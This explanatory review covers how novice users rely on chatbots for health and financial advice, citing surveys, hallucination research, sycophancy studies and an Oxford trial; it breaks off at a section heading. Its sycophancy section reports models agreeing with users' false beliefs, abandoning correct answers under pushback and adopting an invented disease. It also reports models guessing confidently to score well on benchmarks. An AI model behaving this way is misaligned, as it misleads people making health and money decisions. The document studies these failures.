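# Novice Users Relying on Chatbots for Health, Sexual and Financial Advice

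## What it means to rely on a chatbot, and how reliance is measured

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. People now ask chatbots questions they might otherwise have taken to a doctor, a financial adviser or a friend, such as what a symptom means, whether a missed pill could lead to pregnancy, or where to put their savings. Many of these people are novice users, meaning that they have no professional training in the subject, however skilled they are with computers. Relying on a chatbot means acting on its answer. Novices who do this benefit when the answer is right and may be harmed when it is wrong, so it matters whether they can tell the difference.

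### One question, five steps

Suppose a woman gets a sudden, severe headache on a Sunday afternoon and asks a chatbot about it.

1. She describes the problem. She types that her head hurts badly, that work has been stressful and that it is probably tension. She leaves out that the pain reached full strength within seconds, because she does not know that this matters. (A headache of that kind can come from bleeding around the brain and needs emergency care.)
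2. The model replies with several paragraphs on tension headaches, a suggestion to rest and take a painkiller, and a line near the end on when to see a doctor.
3. She judges the reply. Does it fit what she feels, and does it sound like something a doctor would tell her?
4. She may check it by opening a source, searching the web or phoning a nurse. Researchers call any such step verification.
5. She acts: she lies down, or she goes to the emergency department.

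The same steps apply when a user asks about investing savings, but they take longer. The user might not mention a credit-card debt, and might then buy an investment whose result takes years to appear.

Research on the subject follows the same course. Surveys establish who starts such exchanges and why, and studies of conversations record what people mention and what the chatbot asks them. In accuracy audits, researchers put set questions about health, sex or money to chatbots, and experts grade the answers. Experiments with users test how they judge and check the replies. Other experiments change the design by adding uncertainty labels, links to sources, warnings or referrals (advice to go to a named kind of person or service), and test whether people then act more wisely.

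### How the model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, up to a cutoff date. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it to give more helpful replies, typically using human ratings. When the woman sends her message, the chatbot's software first puts hidden instructions, called a "pre-prompt", in front of it. These set out what kind of answer to give and what to avoid (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). The model then continues the whole text with a reply.

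Without web search, a chatbot's reply is based on the conversation and what the model learned in training. With web search, software finds pages that match the question and adds their text to the prompt, which the model uses to generate its answer. This helps with recent information, such as this month's savings rates, and can give the user links to open. The answer can still be wrong, because the model may misinterpret a good page. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that such tools shift the verification problem elsewhere but do not solve it.

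A model hallucinates when it fluently states something that is false or has no basis in any source. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and none said it didn't know. Claude answered that PGGB was an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

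Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to pre-training. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur throughout its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This bound applies to the model straight after pre-training, and later training lowers the error rate. By the same reasoning, a model should do well on the common causes of headache, which thousands of pages repeat, and worse on the exit fee of a small pension fund.

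The other part of their explanation is how developers score models. Most tests count the share of questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and models score better by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini (2025). But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported that GPT-5, the company's flagship model that year, hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so.

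Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. Fine-tuning encourages it by rewarding replies that seem helpful. The woman's remark that her headache is "probably tension" could lead a model to agree with her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects several measurements from 2025. In tests on medical and mathematical questions, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, and in 14.7% they dropped a right answer for a wrong one after the user objected. In tests on seven model families, when the user merely stated an opinion, models agreed with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

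The behaviour persists in more recent tests. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models diagnose cases while another model played a patient who kept repeating a belief about the illness. In its illustrative case, the patient reported no new symptoms but insisted on an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", and within one turn Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked it above the correct diagnosis. One case can't show how often this happens, and Gemma-3-27B is a fairly small model.

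Users do little to discourage chatbots from agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. According to Stanford (2026), where the researchers work, participants became more convinced that they were right and preferred the agreeable AI.

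### Judging an answer without knowing the subject

A neurologist can check a chatbot's reply about headaches against what she already knows, but a novice asks because she lacks that knowledge. She can notice that a reply contradicts itself or ignores something she wrote, but she can test little else in the content, so she falls back on how the answer looks and sounds. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list citations, an orderly layout and a confident tone among the features that make a model seem expert, and warn that users mistake polish for reliability. Length has a similar effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The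 Decision to Verify*, cite a study whose participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

These cues are somewhat useful between people, because someone who bluffs about medicine usually slips up sooner or later. An LLM produces true and invented statements by the same process and in the same style, so readers cannot use fluency to tell them apart. Sycophancy also makes agreement with one's own view a less reliable cue. A reply that confirms the woman's guess about tension feels right to her, but the model may have produced it because of her guess.

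### Reliance, trust and two kinds of error

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something a person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice. The woman with the headache may likewise doubt the chatbot but lie down anyway, because her doctor's office is closed on Sundays. A questionnaire about trust would not show that she followed the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that many also collected ratings of trust or confidence, which do not necessarily show whether people follow the right advice.

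Appropriate reliance on a chatbot means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If the woman has a bleed but stays in bed because she accepts a reply attributing her symptoms to tension, she has overrelied. If she ignores correct advice to go to hospital at once because she thinks chatbots tell everyone to go, she has underrelied.

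Counting how often people follow advice cannot measure good judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two such counts. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopted the system's decision. Neither accounts for the quality of the advice, so a person who accepts all of it scores 100% on both, even when some of it is wrong.

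Schemmer and colleagues get round this with a fixed sequence. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. They discard the cases in which advice and first answer agree, since nobody can see whether a person who ends up where she began was relying on the advice or on herself. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases first wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{all cases first wrong, advice right}}$$

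$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases first right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{all cases first right, advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to the right one when the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the advice is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each.

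Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 200 people who used a text classifier to help them sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The reviews were chosen so that the classifier was wrong half the time. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%, so the main failing was underreliance. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the classifier's label, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly, at 69.45%. These levels probably do not carry over to chatbots, because the classifier gave a one-line answer rather than a chatbot's paragraphs of argument, and a mistake cost participants a 12-cent bonus.

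### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices must choose between staying at home and going to hospital in 100 cases like the headache. They choose correctly in 60 cases on their own, while a chatbot's advice is right in 80. Two versions of the chatbot give identical advice, one in a terse sentence and the other in warm, confident paragraphs.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right, terse version | Final answer right, confident version |
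|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 70 | 77 |

The confident version raises overall accuracy from 70% to 77%. Relative AI reliance rises from 12/30 (40%) to 24/30 (80%), while relative self-reliance falls from 8/10 (80%) to 3/10 (30%). With the terse version, two people give up a right answer on the chatbot's advice, and with the confident version, seven do. Accuracy counts every case the same, so it can favour the worse version. If those seven people had meant to go to hospital with a bleed, and the twelve extra corrections only spared people a needless trip, the terse version would be better despite its lower accuracy.

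It also gives the two ratios unequal weight. In this example, good advice can improve thirty cases and bad advice can make only ten go wrong, so accuracy can rise even if resistance falls sharply. The imbalance grows with better models, because a loss of resistance affects the total less when errors are rarer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the errors of more capable models are harder to detect, and conclude that measuring overreliance becomes more important as models improve.

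Judging reliance by accuracy alone would favour people who copied the chatbot every time, since they would score 80%, above both groups in the table. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which reliance counts as appropriate only if people with advice do better than either the people or the AI alone. Here that means beating 80%, and someone who could always tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones would reach 90%. The conflict between accuracy and resistance to wrong advice also appears outside this invented example. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that an LLM made physicians more accurate overall, but that they resisted its wrong answers far less often when the citations seemed to support those answers.

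### When there is no first answer

Both ratios depend on a participant's first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Participants can easily give a first answer when the task is to label a hotel review. The woman with the headache had at most a hunch, and someone asking where to invest for the first time may not have even a hunch. An experimenter can make a participant guess, but she then has to keep or change an answer she would never have acted on. Guessing may also make her think harder than she would at home.

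Many studies of chatbots therefore do not ask people for a first answer, and instead record how often they agree with the chatbot when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues showed each of 199 participants a chatbot's answers to six questions, three right and three wrong, and recorded how often participants agreed with the chatbot and how often they were correct. They also tracked which web pages participants opened.

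Agreement with wrong answers is easy to record but harder to interpret, because it counts both people whom the chatbot misled and people who would have been wrong anyway. In the worked example, the advice is wrong in 20 cases. Users of the terse version end up agreeing with it in 12 of them (60%), but in ten of those 12 they had the same wrong answer to begin with. Users of the confident version agree in 17 of the 20 (85%), including seven cases where the chatbot misled them. Adding a comparison group that answers without a chatbot solves much of this problem. That group would get about ten of the 20 cases wrong, so any excess over ten can be attributed to the chatbot. This method measures the effect on a group but cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

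All of these measures are harder to apply to real conversations. A reply about a headache may contain a diagnosis, a painkiller dose and a warning, and the user may follow the dose but ignore the warning. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that influence also builds up over several turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance to record. When a question has no agreed right answer, they propose judging reliance by its outcome, such as whether the person reached her goal. That test can be misleading for decisions about savings. Someone who puts all her savings into one company's shares on a chatbot's suggestion may double her money, and her reliance would count as appropriate if judged by outcome alone. Experts can avoid rewarding luck by grading the advice on what was known that day, though they will sometimes disagree about what a sensible investor should have done.

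## Who asks chatbots for personal advice, and why

About a third of American adults have asked a chatbot about their health, and smaller shares of adults in the US and the UK use one for questions about money. These survey figures vary a good deal with the wording of the question.

### Asking about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In it, 34% said they had used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all respondents, 25% had used them to work out the cause of symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

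Younger adults are more likely to ask chatbots for advice, with 44% of those under 30 doing so compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Use also rises with education and income. Among college graduates, 44% ask chatbots about health, compared with 23% of people who never went to college. The share is 48% in upper-income households and 28% in lower-income ones.

Other American polls give similar totals. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. In the previous year, 32% had asked AI for health information or advice, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults that May and found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement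 Healthcare Visits*, put the share at 25%, based on a survey of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup ran with the nonprofit West Health in late 2025.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. A quarter had used a chatbot for health advice as well as contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another National Health Service (NHS) service, and 15% had used a chatbot instead. People could choose both answers, so the two shares overlap.

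Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Among those who used AI, one in five always or often relied on it for medical matters, one in six for finance and just over one in ten for legal questions. Around half of AI users trusted the answers to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of frequent users.

### Why the percentages differ

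Pew's surveys differ widely on how many Americans get health information from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, a survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025, found that 22% did so at least sometimes and 7% often or extremely often. Eight months later the figure was 34%, but that survey asked whether people had ever done so, which includes those who had done it only once. Some of the rise is probably real, since KFF also found rapid growth. The later survey also listed eight reasons one by one, which tends to remind people of occasions they would otherwise forget.

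Survey counts also depend on whether people are asked about "information" or "advice". Someone who asks a chatbot what "elevated ferritin" means has sought information, but may well answer no to a question about advice. Including other AI tools in the question can raise the count further. Gallup and West Health asked about AI tools as well as chatbots, and 55% of recent users had used AI built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* covers a different Gallup report, in which only 16% of adults turned to AI chatbots for medical information.

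| Survey | Fieldwork | What the question covered | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues, US | June 2026 | Ever used a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF, US | February–March 2026 | Used AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, US | May 2026 | Uses AI for health information or advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Raynes and Maese, US | October–December 2025 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
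| Pew Research Center, US | October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| King's College London, UK | March 2026 | Has used a chatbot for health advice instead of a GP or other NHS service | 15% |

Percentages also depend on who is counted. Detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that 29% of chatbot users consult one when deciding whether to see a doctor, which is equivalent to the 15% of all adults cited above. Online panels leave out people who rarely use the internet, so they probably overstate the use of AI. In the King's College London panel, 72% had used a chatbot, whereas *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 54% of adults use AI tools. The questions differed, so the makeup of the panel accounts for only part of that gap.

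### Asking about money

The best UK figures on asking AI about money come from *AI Consumer Research*, a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. In its online survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of these users, 72% asked it to summarise or explain something, and 61% asked what they should do, given the information they supplied. About a quarter uploaded personal data such as bank statements.

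People use AI most for financial questions they would normally take to an adviser. About a third of those who had shopped for pensions or investments in the past year used AI to help, as did nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. Only 40% of all respondents knew that users have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose chatbot gives them bad investment advice. Among people who used AI for their finances, 41% mistakenly believed they had a right to complain to the provider or could take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms.

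Commercial surveys give much higher figures. According to FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech* (2026), Lloyds Banking Group found that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past 12 months to help manage their money. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) reports that 49% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries had used AI for savings and investment decisions within six months. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, Lloyds as a bank and EY as a consultancy that works for banks. The wording of the questions also explains some of the gap. "Help manage their money" over a year could cover a single question about a supermarket budget, while the FCA asked about current use, task by task. The FCA's figure is the safer estimate of how many people take financial advice from chatbots.

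Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a study by Gallup and Edward Jones, an investment firm that employs human advisers. The sample was 5,075 people aged 21 and over, according to Fortune (2026). Three quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those seekers had used AI, which is about 13% or 14% of all adults. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) mistakenly gives 18% as the share of all US adults.

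Age matters for financial advice as it does for health. About one in four Gen Z adults and millennials had used AI for financial guidance, against 7% of baby boomers. In Canada, around 30% of the two younger generations had. Financial stress made less difference. Gallup sorted people by how secure and in control of their finances they felt, and 21% of the "financially stressed" guidance-seekers had used AI, compared with 15% of the "financially fulfilled". The gap in professional help was far larger, with 14% of the stressed group having worked with a financial adviser, against 60% of the fulfilled group. Stressed users are therefore much less likely to have a qualified person who could catch a chatbot's mistake.

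### Adolescents

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful youth survey, which concerns mental health. The survey, done for the research institute RAND in November 2025, covered a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people, compared with 13.1% in RAND's previous survey. Of those who had asked, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful.

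Of roughly 190 young users, 63.3% had told nobody about their chatbot conversations. A parent or doctor who doesn't know about these conversations can't correct a bad answer or notice that the young person needs more help. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

McBain and colleagues also compared groups while holding other characteristics constant. The odds of having sought such advice were 2.1 times as high for females as for males, 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, and 1.89 times as high for those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months as for those who had not. This last result counts against the idea that chatbots mainly reach young people who have no contact with care. People in distress may try every source of help available, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether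 they turned to a physician or a chatbot first.

A school survey found higher figures, partly because it asked about social and emotional support as well as mental health. That broader category includes help with a quarrel with a friend, which few teenagers would call a mental health problem. Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, surveyed 2,458 pupils aged 11 to 18 at eight schools in late 2025. About three quarters had used a chatbot, and their average age at first use was 12.75. About half (49.5%) reported using one for social or emotional support, 21% had shared mental health concerns with one, and around 13% had used one to improve their mental health.

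Myers and colleagues found that pupils in grades six to eight sought social and emotional support from chatbots more often than older pupils, whereas the youngest group in the RAND survey was the least likely to seek mental health advice. In the Myers study, 65% of pupils thought AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. Only 53% of eligible pupils took part, and eight schools cannot represent a whole country, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of use than of how common each is nationally.

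### The reasons people give

PBS News (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she said.

Speed is the reason people give most often. In the March KFF poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health named quick or immediate information as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with one. In the UK, 46% of users in the King's College London survey cited convenience, 45% were curious what the chatbot would say, and 39% weren't sure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP. People in that last group are asking for triage, a decision on how urgently they need care, which is harder for a chatbot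 than explaining a term.

Cost and access are less common reasons overall, but they matter much more to some groups than to others. eMarketer's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* reports that in the West Health-Gallup survey, 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 21% had no time for one and 16% couldn't get an appointment. Fourteen per cent said they could not pay, ranging from 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year to 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. In the KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 named the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

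These results fit Pew's finding that richer and better-educated people use chatbots for health more. A well-off graduate may ask a chatbot out of convenience and still see a doctor. People on low incomes ask less often, but when they do, they are more likely to be using the chatbot instead of a visit they can't afford. In the UK, where seeing a GP is free, users mentioned delays more often than cost. A quarter said they were waiting too long for NHS services, and only 11% mentioned the cost of private alternatives.

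Embarrassment is another motive. In Pew's June survey, 18% of adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, a reason that applies especially to questions about sex. Among KFF's users, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. A quarter of the British users wanted to discuss their concerns anonymously. Money can be embarrassing too, and 31% of AI users in the FCA survey agreed that wider use of AI would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person.

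People who ask chatbots for personal advice want privacy mostly from other people. They are less sure that the companies that run chatbots will keep their information private. KFF found that 77% of adults worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records.

### Before, between and after appointments

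Most people who ask chatbots about health also see doctors. Among recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey, 59% had used AI for research before a visit and 56% after one. Almost half (46%) said it made them more confident when talking to a provider.

Surveys like these capture a single moment, but *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients with various conditions for four weeks. The patients kept daily diaries of how they used LLMs and what they thought of them, then gave long interviews. Cao and colleagues sorted the uses into four groups: weighing decisions about care, including ones patients then negotiated with clinicians; preparing for and following up conversations with doctors; getting emotional support; and making sense of medical language. One patient with a perforated eardrum used the model in all four ways at different points in the illness.

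The diaries show that an answer can affect care well after the chat ends, for instance by changing what a patient asks at the next appointment. They can't show how common this is, because Cao and colleagues recruited people to watch them use LLMs. The researchers also told participants at the start that the tools did not replace medical care, which may have made them more cautious than people at home.

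A doctor can correct a chatbot's mistaken advice only if the patient mentions it. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* cites a February survey by Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, in which 23% of patients had hidden their use of AI and another 24% said they would. The usual reason was fear of being judged. The evidence is thin, and a booking company's survey reported second-hand is weak support for exact figures.

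### Skipping professional care

In the UK, 21% of people who had used AI for health advice, or about 9% of all adults, said they had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* is a narrower American measure, covering only the past month and only visits people "otherwise would have" made. Fourteen per cent of recent users reported skipping such a visit.

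Raynes and Maese project that 14 million American adults have skipped a visit, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) puts the one in four adults who use AI for health at just over 66 million people. If 14% of them skipped a visit, the total would be about 9 million. The question probably went to a larger group than AI health users, since West Health-Gallup lists 2,407 respondents for it, about 43% of the full sample. Millions of people report skipping a visit by either estimate, but the exact total is uncertain.

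KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a professional. Not all of the rest skipped care they needed, since many questions about diet or a mild cold don't require a doctor.

The same problem affects the stricter questions. Someone who stays at home with a cold on a chatbot's advice would give the survey the same answer as someone who does so with a bleed around the brain. Survey researchers can't tell appropriate reliance from overreliance because they don't know what was wrong with each person.

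In the King's College London survey, 76% of people who had used AI for health advice said it had encouraged them to seek professional advice at some point. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify a health issue earlier.

### Helpful is not the same as accurate

People who use chatbots for health are mostly pleased with them. In Pew's June survey, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. KFF found that 92% of those who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied.

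These ratings don't measure whether the answers were right. A wrong answer that calms someone down can feel as helpful as a correct one, at least until the illness gets worse. People who found their first answers useless have probably stopped asking, so a survey of users misses them.

In Pew's October survey, 48% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate, compared with 65% for information from health care providers. Recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey were split almost evenly between trusting the information, distrusting it and doing neither, though only 4% strongly trusted it. Eleven per cent said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that users failed to recognise and includes safe advice that they wrongly believed was unsafe.

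Others are far more confident. *Digital Consumer Trends*, a UK survey by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 38% of those who had asked generative AI for health advice believed its information was always factually accurate. Pew found that 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so less often. Good experiences may have built frequent users' trust, or people who already trust chatbots may ask them more often. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

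## What users tell the chatbot and what it asks them

Novices often leave out details that matter, as the woman with the headache did, so a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when its model would have answered correctly from a full description. A doctor asks for missing details. Before diagnosing stomach pain, for example, a doctor will ask where it hurts, how badly, and whether it comes and goes. But with a chatbot, the user usually decides what to mention and when to end the conversation.

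Users can also miss the right answer when the chatbot gives it. A reply might list four possible conditions with the correct one third, and the user might remember only the first. Tests that give a model a complete written case miss both problems, because no user has to describe the case or act on the answer.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial that ran between August and October 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to imagine having a health problem at home.

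Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems such as gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant facts about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

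The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used chatbots running on 2024 models, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each person answered for one or two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

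When given the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for a control group who used their usual sources.

None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the same care as the doctors. About 43% of all answers matched the doctors' choice, compared with 20% expected from random guessing and an average of 56.3% for the models alone. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed.

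The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates what went wrong in the conversations. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. A model can easily list many conditions, whereas participants typed 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, since people in both groups answered the same way.

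### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for the conditions the chatbot had mentioned, which shows where right answers were lost. The figures below are for GPT-4o, except in the final row, which gives the highest share in any chatbot group. GPT-4o's users may have done worse than that.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition | Out of 600 | Change from the stage before |
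|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers from the whole scenario | 94.7% | 568 | |
| GPT-4o mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 394 | −29.0 points |
| The participant names it in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 207 | At least −31.2 points |

About three in ten of the right answers that GPT-4o could produce from the full case never came up in its conversations with participants. Of those that did, at least 47% were missing from the participants' final answers. The true share may be higher, because some participants will have thought of a relevant condition without the chatbot's help.

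Better questions alone would raise participants' accuracy to at most slightly above the control group's. If such questions raised the share of conversations that mention a relevant condition to 94.7%, but participants still kept at most 52.5% of what they were told, their final answers would be right in at most 49.7% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group.

Participants had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The three models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

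### What people left out

To see how conversations failed, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to the model's questions. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be between about 36% and 70%.

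One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although each detail could have pointed to gallstones. Participants omitted such details even though the scenario included them. Messages from people with a real illness could be better or worse, because they have no written scenario to copy from but know their own symptoms and have more reason to describe them carefully.

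Two people given the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of how inconsistent models can be, but only one user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which may partly explain the different advice. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked how fast the pain came on before recommending rest.

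Several users mostly asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the chatbot was likely to cover. One user deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

Some of the failures came from the models. In two conversations the model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others it focused its answer on an incidental term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One user got both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes corrected a model's mistake. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

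### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model can give health advice. An exam question sets out the relevant facts in clinical language and offers a few options, so it tests what the model can do once someone has gathered those facts. Bean and colleagues compared the trial's results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

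The researchers repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, which looks like a better test because it involves a conversation. GPT-4o read the scenario, described the symptoms in everyday words to one of the three chatbots, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The simulated patients did much better than people on both, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%.

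Simulated patients were also poor at showing where people would struggle. When simulated patients scored ten points higher in one scenario than another on the choice of care, people scored only about two to three points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. One reason is that simulated patients hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

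A language model given a written case is good at picking out and passing on the medically important details, which novices find hard. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same tendency outside medicine when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more and objected less often when something went wrong.

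Newer tests try to correct for this by making the simulated patient less forthcoming. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a second model plays the patient using a list of facts, revealing each one only when the model being tested asks for it and answering "Not sure" to any question the list doesn't cover. This tests whether a model asks good questions, but real patients also misunderstand questions, answer half of them or mention something irrelevant.

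### Chatbots compared with search engines

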